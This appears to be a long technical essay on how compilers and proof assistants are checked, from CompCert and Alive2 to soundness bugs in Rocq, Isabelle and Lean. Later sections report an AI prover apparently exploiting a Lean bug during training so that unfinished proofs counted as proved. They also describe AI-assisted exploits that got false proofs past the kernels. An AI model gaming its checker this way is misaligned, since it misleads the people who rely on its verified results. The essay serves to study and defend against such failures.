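Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, their program for writing random C programs. Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard, so each program it writes has only one correct output. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong.

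In three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 new bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The GCC developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority. The method would miss an error that all the compilers shared, but they never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

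CompCert's errors were in different places from those of the other compilers. Six were in its front end, the part that first interprets the C program, which had no proof at the time. In one of these, CompCert's code returned "false" for the test "−1 <= (1 && x)", which should always be "true" because the part in brackets is either 0 or 1. Two more came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. The description left out the 16-bit limit on a number in an instruction that reserves memory, so CompCert could produce an instruction that doesn't exist. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it.

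The other compilers all had bugs in their middle stages, where optimisation takes place. CompCert had proofs for those stages, and Yang and colleagues found no bugs in them after about six years of processor time. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could no longer find cases of wrong code being generated. This is strong evidence that the proofs worked. The errors that Csmith did find in CompCert were all in the trusted computing base.

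### Alive2 and its limits

Alive2, which Lopes and colleagues built for LLVM, is probably the validator that compiler developers have used most. It needs no changes to the compiler. It takes a function before and after an optimisation, translates both versions into logical formulas, and uses the SMT solver Z3 to search for an input on which refinement fails. If Z3 finds one, Alive2 reports it as a counterexample.

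Necula's experience had shown how much false alarms matter, and Lopes and colleagues aimed for none, accepting that Alive2 would miss some bugs. Its main limitation is that it replaces each loop with a fixed number of copies of the loop's contents and considers only the runs that finish within that number. If the limit is 8 and an error first appears on the ninth pass, Alive2 accepts the wrong code. Some optimisations need a high limit. If the compiler combines 32 passes into one, Alive2 needs 64 copies of the original loop to cover just two passes of the new one.

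To see how much this matters, Lopes and colleagues picked 36 known LLVM bugs at random, and Alive2 detected 29. It missed five because it assumed that a function call never changes the caller's local variables, even when the called function has their addresses. Of the other two, one involved an infinite loop and the other appeared only after about 65,000 loop iterations. When Alive2 accepts a change, it prints "Transformation seems to be correct!", and the word "seems" is appropriate because Alive2 can miss bugs.

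Many questions are also too hard for Z3 to answer in time. When a question times out, Alive2 can't determine whether the change is correct. When Lopes and colleagues compiled five ordinary programs, including the database SQLite, LLVM changed functions about 24,400 times. With a limit of one minute per question, Alive2 accepted 22% of these changes and rejected 0.3%. It ran out of time or memory on 24%, and most of the rest used features it didn't support. Raising the limit to five minutes increased the number of accepted changes by less than 5%.

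If LLVM had kept only the changes that Alive2 accepted, it would have lost more than three quarters of its optimisations in this test. Developers therefore use Alive2 to find bugs and don't require every compilation to pass it. This is a much weaker safeguard than the SAT Competition's use of checkers, because the code that people run has usually not gone through Alive2.

Translation validation has been very successful at finding bugs. Lopes and colleagues ran their validator, Alive2, on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own tests, all of which LLVM normally passed. Many of these tests only look for an expected instruction in the output, while Alive2 compares the meaning of the code before and after optimization. It led to 47 new bug reports, and developers had fixed 28 of the bugs by the time the paper appeared.

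One bug occurred when LLVM optimized code that adds four 8-bit numbers, a + b + c + d. The original code marked every addition as never overflowing. To save time, LLVM computed a + c and b + d simultaneously, but it kept the marks on the new additions. With a = c = 100 and b = d = −100, the original order gives 0, 100 and 0, which all fit in a signed 8-bit integer. But a + c is 200, which doesn't fit, so the result of the new code is undefined. The fix was to remove the marks from the new additions.

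*Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, by Berger, Briles and colleagues, reports that by 2025 more than 1,300 changes to LLVM had mentioned Alive2 as evidence that they were correct. A smaller tool of this kind for GCC found a few bugs in the compiler when run on GCC's test suites, according to *GCC Translation Validation* (kristerw, 2022).

### Disagreements about what the language means

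A validator needs an exact definition of the compiler's internal language, and it applies that definition to every part of the compiler. Hundreds of people work on LLVM, and their main guide to its internal language is a reference document in ordinary English. Where the document was vague, developers had made different assumptions, so Alive2 kept rejecting optimisations that were correct under one assumption and wrong under another.

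The worst case involved "poison", LLVM's name for the result of certain invalid operations. Most calculations that use a poison value also produce poison. Suppose a program returns y if x is true, and "false" otherwise. LLVM often simplified this to "x and y". If x is false and y is poison, the original returns "false", because it never uses y, but "x and y" is poison. Whether this simplification is correct depends on how LLVM's operation for choosing between two values handles poison. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible rules and found that different parts of LLVM followed different ones, and that these parts together had turned correct programs into wrong machine code.

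To fix this, the developers had to agree on a rule, then change the reference document and every part of the compiler that broke the rule. Lopes and colleagues wrote five changes to the document and contributed to three more. Sometimes the validator had to change instead. Lopes and colleagues had reported several optimisations as wrong under their reading of an instruction that rearranges lists of numbers, but the developers chose a different reading. In 2021, the developers still had not agreed on a rule for one conversion between decimal and whole numbers, because each of the two possible rules made some existing optimisation incorrect.

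Lopes and colleagues write that they don't insist on their own version of the language, only that LLVM follow some consistent version. For an established system like LLVM, writing the specification was therefore part of the checking and could not be finished beforehand. It also took negotiation, because people often had to decide what the language should mean.

### From optimisation to machine code

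Alive2 compares programs in LLVM's internal language, so it can't detect errors that LLVM makes later, when it produces machine code. LLVM's back ends, which handle these last stages, contain more than a million lines of code. Berger and colleagues extended the method to the back end for 64-bit ARM processors, which most phones use. Their tool, arm-tv, translates the ARM code back into LLVM's internal language and has Alive2 compare the result with the original.

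The comparison is only useful if the translation back is correct. Berger and colleagues generated the translator automatically from ARM's formal specification of its processors, which is less likely to contain mistakes than a handwritten description. They also had to extend Alive2, because ARM code treats memory as one long row of bytes, while LLVM's language treats it as separate blocks. The tool also checks that functions follow the conventions for calling one another, such as which registers to leave unchanged.

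They found 45 bugs, one of which was a security risk. Under LLVM's rules, if a program tries to change an entry beyond the end of a fixed-length list of numbers, the result is poison, but the ARM code could write to memory outside the list. One weakness of the method is that arm-tv simplifies the translated code with LLVM's own optimiser before the comparison. This puts part of the compiler back into the trusted computing base, and an error in the optimiser could hide a bug in the back end.

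### When a language model writes the optimisation

A validator doesn't depend on where the new code came from, so a language model can take the compiler's place. In work published in 2025, Jubi Taneja and colleagues had a model rewrite loops to process several numbers at once. They tested the new loops for obvious mistakes and gave the model the results so it could try again. They then used Alive2 to compare the new loops with the originals. The new loops were up to 9.4 times as fast as the output of leading compilers, but Alive2 could confirm only 38% of the rewrites in a standard collection as correct. Some of the rest may also be correct, since Alive2 has particular trouble with loops and memory.

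Shorter pieces of code suit the method better. A tool called LPO gives a language model a few LLVM instructions and asks for a more efficient version. If Alive2 finds a counterexample, LPO returns it to the model, which tries again. In one test, LPO rediscovered up to 22 of 25 improvements that people had already suggested to LLVM's developers. Alive2 checks code only up to a limited number of times around a loop, so passing its check is stronger evidence of correctness when the code has no loops.

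Neither result shows how many wrong rewrites Alive2 accepted. Alive2 missed 7 of 36 known LLVM bugs, but that is only a rough guide, because the people who introduced those bugs weren't writing code to satisfy Alive2. A model that keeps trying until Alive2 accepts its code could arrive at an error that Alive2 can't detect, even if nobody intended it to.

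## How often have proof checkers themselves been wrong?

Many of the guarantees described so far depend on a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Isabelle checked the proofs about LEDA's checkers, and Rocq checked those about CompCert. A soundness bug in such a system lets it accept a false statement. One false statement, such as 0 = 1, is usually enough to let someone prove any theorem, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction.

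### How a kernel keeps the trusted part small

Most of the code in a proof assistant searches for proofs, and there is far too much of it to inspect. In the 1970s Robin Milner found a way to leave nearly all of it outside the trusted computing base. His system, Edinburgh LCF, came with a new programming language, ML, in which "theorem" is a type of data that only one small module, the kernel, can create. The kernel provides one function for each basic rule of logic, such as a function that takes the theorems "if p then q" and "p" and returns the theorem "q".

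Other code can call these functions in any order, but ML's type checker rejects any program that makes a theorem another way. A bug in the search code may stop it from finding a proof, but can't make it produce a false theorem. Isabelle and HOL Light, a small system by John Harrison, both follow this LCF design.

An LCF kernel doesn't have to store the proof, which saved Milner a lot of memory, but a sceptic who wants to recheck the result has to rerun the whole system. Other systems store each proof in a form that a small, separate program can recheck. They meet the "de Bruijn criterion", named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who began the proof-checking project Automath in the late 1960s. Rocq and Lean both meet it by storing a proof as an expression, which they check by working out its type, as Necula and Lee's checker did. The stored proof is a certificate, and anyone who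 distrusts Lean's own kernel can write another checker for it.

### What lies outside the kernel

Kernels range from about 400 lines in HOL Light to several thousand in Lean and roughly 20,000 or more in Rocq. Rocq and Lean have richer logics, and their kernels include shortcuts for long calculations, which HOL Light has to carry out one basic rule at a time.

A user of HOL Light has to trust more than the 400 lines of its kernel. The LCF design relies on the programming language to protect theorems, and Harrison wrote HOL Light in OCaml, a version of ML that for many years let programs change a piece of text in place. A user could prove the trivial theorem "T" (true), then overwrite the constant's name in memory with "F" (false). HOL Light would then have "false" as a theorem, even though every rule in the kernel was correct. By default, newer versions of OCaml no longer let programs change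 text in place.

Users also have to know what they have proved. A file can redefine "+" so that "1 + 1 = 3" is true of some other operation, and the kernel will rightly accept the proof. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) proposed a tool for adversarial settings such as AI-generated proofs and proof bounties. If it passed a proof whose statement didn't match the intended one, he wanted developers to treat the error as seriously as a kernel bug.

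Lean's developers now offer *Comparator*, a tool that checks an untrusted proof against a statement the user supplies separately. It needs one program to isolate the untrusted code and another to export the proof, so a user who relies on its result is trusting both programs as well as the kernel.

### The bugs that people found

Rocq's developers publish a list of critical bugs, which could let someone prove a false statement. Before people began using AI to attack proof assistants, the list grew by about one bug a year. In January 2026 Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, put Isabelle's rate at about one a decade. HOL Light has few known soundness bugs, though nobody seems to keep a list like Rocq's for it.

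A typical Rocq bug was in the virtual machine that speeds up its calculations. A data type lists the forms its values can take, and the virtual machine stored the number of each form in a single byte. In a type with more than 256 forms, two forms could get the same number. The virtual machine then treated them as equal, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. Hardly anyone defines a type that large, so ordinary users were unlikely to run into the bug.

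The best-known Isabelle bug was in its rules for definitions. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published it in 2015, and it takes three steps:

1. Declare a constant c that is either true or false, without saying which.
2. Define a type T whose only values are "true" and c.
3. Define c as the statement "T has two different values".

If c is true, T has only one value, so c is false. If c is false, T has two values, so c is true. Isabelle was supposed to reject circular definitions, but it checked only for constants that referred to one another directly, so it missed this one, in which c depended on itself through the type T.

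*Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. Lean's designers had wanted to avoid Rocq's troubles, which *Lean4Lean* attributes to the many interacting features in Rocq's kernel, so they chose a simpler logic and encouraged people to write external checkers. Lean 4, the current version, at first had no complete external checker, and its kernel had bugs. In one, the kernel did not check that it had succeeded in replacing a name by its definition. A malformed proof could make this step fail, which corrupted the kernel's memory.

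Ordinary testing finds few of these errors. *Lean4Lean* explains that soundness bugs tend to be in places the developers didn't test because they hadn't considered that anything could go wrong there. People found the errors by studying the theory, rereading the code, writing a second checker or noticing odd behaviour.

These rates are hard to compare because Rocq has a larger kernel and a public list of bugs, while Paulson's figure is one expert's count. They also measure how often people find bugs, so they are a poor guide to how many a system contains. If Rocq gains and loses one soundness bug a year, and each survives for five years before someone notices it, then about five are present at any time. Paulson doesn't claim that Isabelle is free of them. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a 2026 post on his blog Machine Logic, he allows that someone may find a monstrous new one tomorrow.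 Makarius Wenzel, Isabelle's main developer, wrote more bluntly in a 2016 message that Kubota quotes that no system of the LCF type had ever been completely correct, and that anyone whose work depended on that assumption should think again.

### Did any published theorem fall?

Apparently, no published theorem with a machine proof has turned out to be false. In a 2016 mailing-list discussion, *Talk on Formal Verification*, one participant knew of no such case. Another replied that people usually demonstrate a soundness bug by proving a contradiction, so each demonstration is itself a formal proof of something false. But those proofs were made to demonstrate bugs, and nobody had believed their conclusions.

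There is some reason to think this record reflects more than luck. When developers fix a kernel, users rerun their existing proofs through the corrected version, and any proof that relied on the bug should now fail. Large libraries have been rechecked this way many times. An honest mathematician is also unlikely to exploit a bug by accident, because they are usually trying to prove something true by ordinary means and would have to hit the bug exactly where the proof had a gap.

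Other mistakes have done more harm than checker bugs. Schmalz (2012) asked on the Isabelle mailing list whether any system gave stronger guarantees than Isabelle, and whether the difference mattered in practice. Paulson replied that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but that he had seen many spoilt by "unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties". His experience suggests that someone using a proof assistant in good faith should worry about the specification before the kernel, but it comes from a time when almost nobody was trying to get a false proof accepted.

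### Several checkers for one proof

One remedy is to run the same proof through several checkers. Lean now has many, including Nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and Lean4Lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself.

A second check takes little computing time. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that compares checkers, measures the computing time each one needs for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The official kernel needs 33.7 minutes and Nanoda needs 16. In a discussion about the Arena (Bailey and Breitner, 2026), Bailey says Nanoda is fast because it has only one job and can therefore use simpler data structures.

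A second check adds more if the two programs make different mistakes. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in a million. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a system that decides whether radar readings justify launching an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

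Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 130. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some programmers had made the same mistake, and others had made different mistakes that affected the same inputs because certain parts of the problem were harder than others.

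Their counts also show how much a second program helps. A program picked at random failed on about 700 of the million inputs. Two picked at random both failed on about 13, a more than fiftyfold reduction, but if their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on fewer than one. The exact factor won't carry over to proof checkers, since these programs were written by students working on a small problem. But checkers for Lean will probably also fail together more often than independent programs would, because the people who write them also work from the same rules and find the same ones difficult.

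The Arena's results suggest the same thing. The Arena runs each checker on 97 invalid proofs, many of them based on past bugs. In late November 2026 it listed 36 entries, including versions in COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX, up from five separate checkers in February. Nine of the 36 accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine accepted the same one. This test is less clean than Knight and Leveson's because some of the six are evidently variants of one another. Nanoda, Lean4Lean and the official kernel rejected all 97, but a developer can fix a checker until it passes a public test, so this is mainly evidence about known bugs.

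Nanoda had failed some of these tests earlier. One of its bugs concerned recursion, which defines a function on whole numbers by giving its value at 0 and a rule for getting from its value at n to its value at n + 1. A proof file contains rules for calculating with such functions, and the checker has to construct the correct rules and compare them with the file's. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, a checker that accidentally compares the file's rules with themselves will accept any rule, and Nanoda accepted a false proof that exploited this mistake until Bailey fixed it.

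For instance, a false rule might always return the value at 0. Addition defined by recursion would then give n + (m + 1) = n for all n and m, so 1 + 1 = 1. But the checker also has built-in arithmetic for particular numbers, which correctly gives 1 + 1 = 2. Together these prove that 1 = 2. A second checker helps most in a case like this, because the official kernel did not have Nanoda's bug and would have caught the false proof.

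Lean4Lean offers less of this protection. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* explains that Carneiro derived it directly from the official C++ code, so it probably shares some of that code's bugs and isn't really independent. Lean4Lean also rejected seven valid proofs in the Arena's tests. One of them, a 1.5-gigabyte file named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, passed both the official kernel and Nanoda, so anyone who required all three checkers to accept a proof would have rejected a valid one.

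An attacker can get a false proof past two checkers with unrelated bugs by exploiting one bug in each. Lean (2026) reports that someone constructed such a proof against the official kernel and Nanoda. Independence in Knight and Leveson's sense does not prevent this, because the attacker chooses the input on which both programs fail. Each extra checker still makes the attack harder, since the attacker has to find another bug and exploit all of them in one proof.

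### Checkers with their own correctness proofs

The other remedy is to verify the checker, as Tan, Heule and Myreen did with cake_lpr, a checker for SAT proofs. A proof assistant is harder to verify because its logic is much richer and users can run their own programs inside it.

In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson, Magnus Myreen, Ramana Kumar and Thomas Sewell presented Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that runs HOL Light's proof scripts with few changes. They proved in HOL4, another proof assistant, that every theorem Candle produces is true according to a formal definition of what statements in its logic mean. The proof covers Candle's machine code, because they compiled it with CakeML, the verified compiler behind cake_lpr. It also holds whatever ML programs users run in Candle, so they cannot forge a theorem by overwriting a name, as they can in HOL Light.

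Such a result still rests on several assumptions:

- HOL4 checked the proof correctly. A bug in HOL4 matters only if this particular proof relied on it, which is unlikely if nobody meant it to.
- The formal definition of the logic is the intended one, and so is the description of the processor. The real processor and operating system have to behave as described.
- The logic is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so the developers had to assume a sufficiently strong set theory.

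A verified checker for Lean would probably matter more, since so many people use Lean. Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean in Lean partly so that he could prove it correct there. He had already shown that Lean's logic is consistent if a standard set theory is, with certain extra axioms about very large sets. The remaining task is to show that the program implements that logic. The proof was under way in 2024, and in May 2025 Rute was still encouraging people to help finish it. The Arena's description from late 2026 mentions only "some metatheory". Lean4Lean can therefore serve as a second checker today, but not yet as a verified one.

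The MetaRocq project has gone further for Rocq and verified a type checker for a large part of its logic. It has the same limit as Candle. The proof is itself in Rocq, so the project had to take one key property of the logic as an axiom, that every calculation eventually stops.

### A verified program and two flaws around it

An experiment from April 2026 shows that a user can end up with a faulty program even when the kernel is right. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved theorems about it in Lean. The main theorem is that compressing and then decompressing data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. A program that never compressed anything would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format and its error-detecting codes.

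kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The author removed the theorems and the documentation, so that an AI agent, Claude, wouldn't know that anyone had verified the code and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, which fed the program 105,823,818 inputs. They found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they did find two other flaws.

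The first was in Lean's runtime system, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime allocates n + 24 bytes of memory, with 24 for its own records. This sum wraps around at 2^64, so if n is 2^64 − 1, the runtime allocates only 23 bytes, and the program then tries to read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file with a listed content size of 2^64 − 1 bytes can trigger this. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that month, and the developers had a fix pending.

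The second flaw was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. This code used the content size stated in the archive without checking it and tried to reserve that much memory, so a tiny file could crash the program. The ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the size of the file. No theorem covered this part of lean-zip.

kirancodes.me compares the result to Yang and colleagues' tests of CompCert, where the errors were also outside the verified parts. The comparison is fair, but the 105 million runs are weaker evidence for the theorems than they seem. The fuzzers looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in code that nobody has verified. The archive code had no theorems and had no memory errors of its own either. The theorems add the guarantee that the data come back unchanged, which a search for crashes hardly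 tests.

Neither flaw made a theorem false. The main theorem is about a mathematical function, and the runtime bug affects how a real machine computes that function. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip itself has compressed. An attacker will send some other file, so ruling out the second flaw would have required a separate theorem, for example that the program never reserves more memory than the file's actual size justifies.

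## What happens when a capable AI works against the checker?

Until recently, nearly everyone who gave a proof to a proof assistant wanted a true theorem. But an AI system trained on the checker's verdicts is rewarded for every proof the checker accepts, including one that exploits a bug.

### An unfinished proof that counted as finished

In April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes Lean proofs. Its training ended with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. DeepSeek describes the main reward as a verdict of correct or incorrect. The model appeared to solve 49 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of university contest problems written in Lean, far more than earlier models had.

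Within a day, a Lean user pointed out that two proofs printed in DeepSeek's paper proved almost nothing (*DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a discussion started by Jiang, 2025). Both contained a command that searches for the next step and leaves a placeholder if it finds none. Lean normally warns that such a proof is unfinished, but DeepSeek's tests had counted these two as complete.

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, traces the problem to Lean's front end, which turns the user's text into something the kernel can check. Version 4.9.0 sometimes gave no warning about the placeholder and never passed the theorem to the kernel. At least three of the model's proofs depended on this bug. Newer versions of Lean had already fixed it, and Rute didn't know whether anyone had known about it before. He first called it a soundness bug, but Patrick Massot objected that the term covers only errors in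 the kernel. Massot was right about the term, but anyone relying on the result would still have seen an unproved theorem marked as proved.

The evidence that training rewarded this trick is indirect but fairly strong. DeepSeek judged its proofs with the affected version of Lean and made no further checks. DeepSeek also reported that the smaller version of the model often used the trick, which Rute found suspicious. The model is unlikely to have learned it from human proofs if nobody knew about the bug.

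The effect on the scores seems to have been small. Users had confirmed only a few bad proofs on PutnamBench. InfoQ (2025) quotes an overly broad claim from Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research group Epoch AI, who had gathered from the Lean discussion that the PutnamBench proofs were "nonsense". On another benchmark, miniF2F, Rute expected DeepSeek to lose a single solution, less than one percentage point. *ProofGate*, a later audit, found no placeholders in any of the 438 miniF2F proofs DeepSeek had released. This conflicts with the bad proof users found in 2025, unless DeepSeek had replaced it before the audit.

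Even a rare exploit can spread quickly in training. Suppose a model makes a thousand attempts at each of a thousand problems that are too hard for it. If one of those million attempts exploits a bug in the checker, only that attempt earns a reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat it. If the bug works for any statement, the model can soon "solve" all thousand problems. A participant in Rute's discussion expected this from every model trained this way, and advised companies to use the safest available checker during training, even if it is slower.

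A model can also earn rewards for worthless proofs without any bug in the software. Rute lists errors in ProverBench, DeepSeek's set of test problems, that made some statements false and others vacuously true. For example, if a problem mistakenly assumes that x is both greater than 3 and less than 2, any conclusion follows. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but the model has learned to look for mistakes in problem statements.

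### Searching for bugs on purpose

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for soundness bugs, giving it tips from experts and asking it to prove a falsehood. It found seven such proofs in Rocq. For Lean it found none that the official kernel accepted, but three that unofficial checkers accepted. If each Rocq proof used a different bug, this one experiment found as many bugs as had previously been found in about seven years.

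Stérin cautioned that the tips had not been equal across systems, so the totals can't be used to rank them. The result for Lean's official kernel was also weak evidence that it had no such bugs. People found several in the kernel that summer, and at least two were already in version 4.28.0, from early 2026.

### What Comparator isolates

Many attacks on Lean use metaprogramming, which lets a Lean file contain programs that run while Lean reads the file. Mathematicians use these programs to define notation and automate routine steps, but the programs can also write to the disk or change what the word "theorem" does. A hostile program that runs in the same process as the kernel can falsify the result even if the kernel has no bugs.

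Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs that might be dishonest, keeps the two apart in four steps:

1. The user writes the statement in a separate file that the solver can't change.
2. Comparator runs the untrusted proof file in a sandbox, where its metaprograms can't reach the rest of the computer.
3. A second program exports the finished proof as plain data, with no code that could run.
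4. Outside the sandbox, Comparator confirms that the exported theorem is the user's statement and uses only permitted axioms. It then has the kernel check the proof.

This would have exposed DeepSeek's three bad proofs, because the export would not have contained the theorem. It also protected against a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found in July 2026 with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A hostile metaprogram could use the bug to get any theorem accepted, but only from inside the kernel's own process (Lean 2026, notes for the corrected version of 22 July). The developers did not consider the bug a new line of attack, because such a program already had more direct ways to cheat.

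Comparator can't catch a false proof in the exported data if the kernel wrongly accepts it. This matters for Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers because, according to Lean, Comparator automatically verifies the solutions there.

### The disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that repeatedly changes a whole number, halving it if it is even and otherwise multiplying it by three and adding one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every positive starting number eventually reaches 1. In nearly a century, nobody has proved it or found an exception.

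On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar, one of the developers of the verified checker Candle, published a Lean "disproof" made with AI help. It contained no placeholders, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of Nanoda accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained what had happened in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

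Three days after Kumar published the disproof, Kiran Gopinathan, who had attacked lean-zip that spring, reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported it. The developers had a fix within an hour and released a corrected version the same day.

The bug in the official kernel was in its handling of nested data types. For instance, a tree can be defined as a value and a list of smaller trees, so the definition of "tree" uses "tree" inside "list". The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler one and checks the simpler one. Part of the original could disappear in the translation, and the kernel never checked that part. Lean (2026) describes this as incomplete handling that bypassed the type checker. De Moura stresses that the error was in the program and that Lean's logic was sound.

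Ordinary users could not have run into the bug, because Lean's front end checks the part that the kernel misses. A metaprogram can avoid that check by passing the definition directly to the kernel. The bad definition also survives export, so Comparator didn't stop this attack.

Nanoda did check the part that the official kernel skipped, but the older version had an unrelated bug, a missing check on a type's name. Kumar's proof contained an expression in that part that the older version wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had reported Nanoda's bug, and its developer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Lean4Lean shared the official kernel's bug, as one would expect of a port.

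The proof was deliberately built to exploit both bugs, but it is less clear why they were found at nearly the same time. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about Nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggests that both bugs were found then because models strong enough to find them had just become available. It is also unclear how much of the idea of combining the bugs came from Kumar and how much from the model.

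The Lean Kernel Arena now includes a test based on this case. According to Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, the current official kernel, Nanoda and Lean4Lean all reject the proof, but the official kernel from version 4.28.0 accepts it. A user with one outdated checker therefore loses part of the protection a second checker offers, and a user with two outdated checkers may lose all of it.

### Further bugs, and a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

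After the Collatz case the developers searched the kernel for similar mistakes. Lean (2026), in the notes for version 4.33.0 of 10 August, lists twelve changes to the kernel:

- Five fix soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug.
- One fixes a possible soundness bug.
- Six correct errors that are not known to affect soundness, or add extra tests as a precaution.

Two of the five soundness bugs could get past Comparator if it used only the official kernel. One was the Collatz bug, and in the other the kernel failed to recognise that certain types might be propositions. Lean has to distinguish propositions from other types because it treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, which would be wrong for ordinary data such as numbers.

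Version 4.33.0 had at least one more soundness bug. Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* describes a proof of "false" that the official kernel accepted because its checks could give inconsistent results about whether a type was a proposition. Other checkers reject the proof, and the developers have since fixed the kernel. The test file is an exported proof, so Comparator would presumably have accepted it unless the user had added a second checker.

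In September the security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of error in Lean while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review. Lean can evaluate an expression by following the mathematical definition or by running compiled machine code, which is much faster. For one function that handles text, the two approaches gave different results on an extreme input. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows how this contradiction can be used to prove any statement. The company chose Fermat's Last Theorem because Anthropic had just announced a 13-million-line formal proof of it.

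The kernel worked correctly here. A proof can use the fast method only by adding an axiom that the compiled result is right, and the kernel may validly derive anything from a false axiom. Lean shows the extra axiom when a user asks what a theorem depends on. Comparator would reject the proof if the user allowed only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's developers proposed a fix about 90 minutes after the report, merged it about 90 minutes later, and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

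### Fragile checkers, or checkers under repair?

The rate at which soundness bugs are discovered has risen sharply. Lean's developers released fixes for five between 22 July and 10 August, whereas even Rocq had averaged only about one a year before people began to attack proof assistants with AI. Some of the increase comes from extra human attention, since finding one bug led the developers to look for similar ones.

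These figures show that Lean's kernel was less reliable than its earlier record suggested, but they don't show that it is getting worse. The Collatz bug and the later bug about propositions had been in the kernel for several versions before anyone reported them. Finding them made the kernel safer, just as LLVM became safer when Alive2 exposed its bugs. The figures don't show how many bugs remain in the kernel.

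Two teams can estimate the number of bugs in a kernel by searching it separately and comparing their lists. Suppose each team finds ten bugs. If eight are on both lists, the second team found 80% of the first team's bugs. If it also found 80% of all the bugs, there are about 12 or 13 in total. If only one bug is on both lists, the same reasoning gives about 100. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many turn up in a second.

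With AI systems, this method would probably underestimate the number of bugs. Two similar models may find the same easy bugs and miss the same difficult ones, just as Knight and Leveson's student programs failed on the same difficult inputs. A later model might find bugs that neither team could. Developers also keep changing the kernel, and each change can introduce a new mistake. A fall in the rate of discovery would be encouraging, but it would mainly show that the current models had run out of bugs they could find.

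It also matters who finds a bug first. Hulin, Gopinathan and Trail of Bits reported the bugs they found, so the developers could fix them quickly. A model that finds a bug during training might exploit it instead, and its developers would see only a rising score.

### More kernels, or a smaller one

De Moura's main remedy is many independent kernels. In slides from June 2026, before the Collatz case, Lean (2026) argues that disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. De Moura still held this view afterwards, noting that the false disproof had needed two separate bugs. But he added that people who rely on a second checker must keep both checkers up to date. The non-profit that develops Lean promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers.

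De Moura made the same case in an October interview with the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*. OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof of hundreds of thousands of lines. De Moura thought it was fair to ask whether Lean had bugs, and replied that community members had run the proof through checkers they had built themselves. Mathematicians were still arguing about whether the theorem answered the original question, and running the proof through more kernels cannot settle that.

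Paulson wants less in the kernel. He wrote *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, in response to the Collatz case. Nested data types illustrate his point. Lean's kernel has to handle them correctly itself, while in Isabelle, code outside the kernel builds them from simpler definitions, so a mistake in that code can't produce a false theorem.

Extra kernels help users immediately, without any change to Lean, and would have caught the later bug about propositions. They help less against an attacker who can find a bug in each of them. A smaller kernel gives every attacker less code to exploit, but removing a feature from an established system is difficult, and long calculations become slower when the kernel has to check each basic step. As a compromise, Breitner has started work on a tool that applies translation validation to a proof checker's input. It translates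 Lean's data types into simpler ones so that a checker for a simpler logic can examine the result.

### A bet on 48 hours

In September 2026 two specialists in formal methods bet $256 on whether a false AI proof would fool the experts within a year. The pessimist wins if all of the following happen:

- someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator;
- at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it on the community's forum;
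- it takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that it is flawed, either because it exploits a bug or because its statement is subtly wrong.

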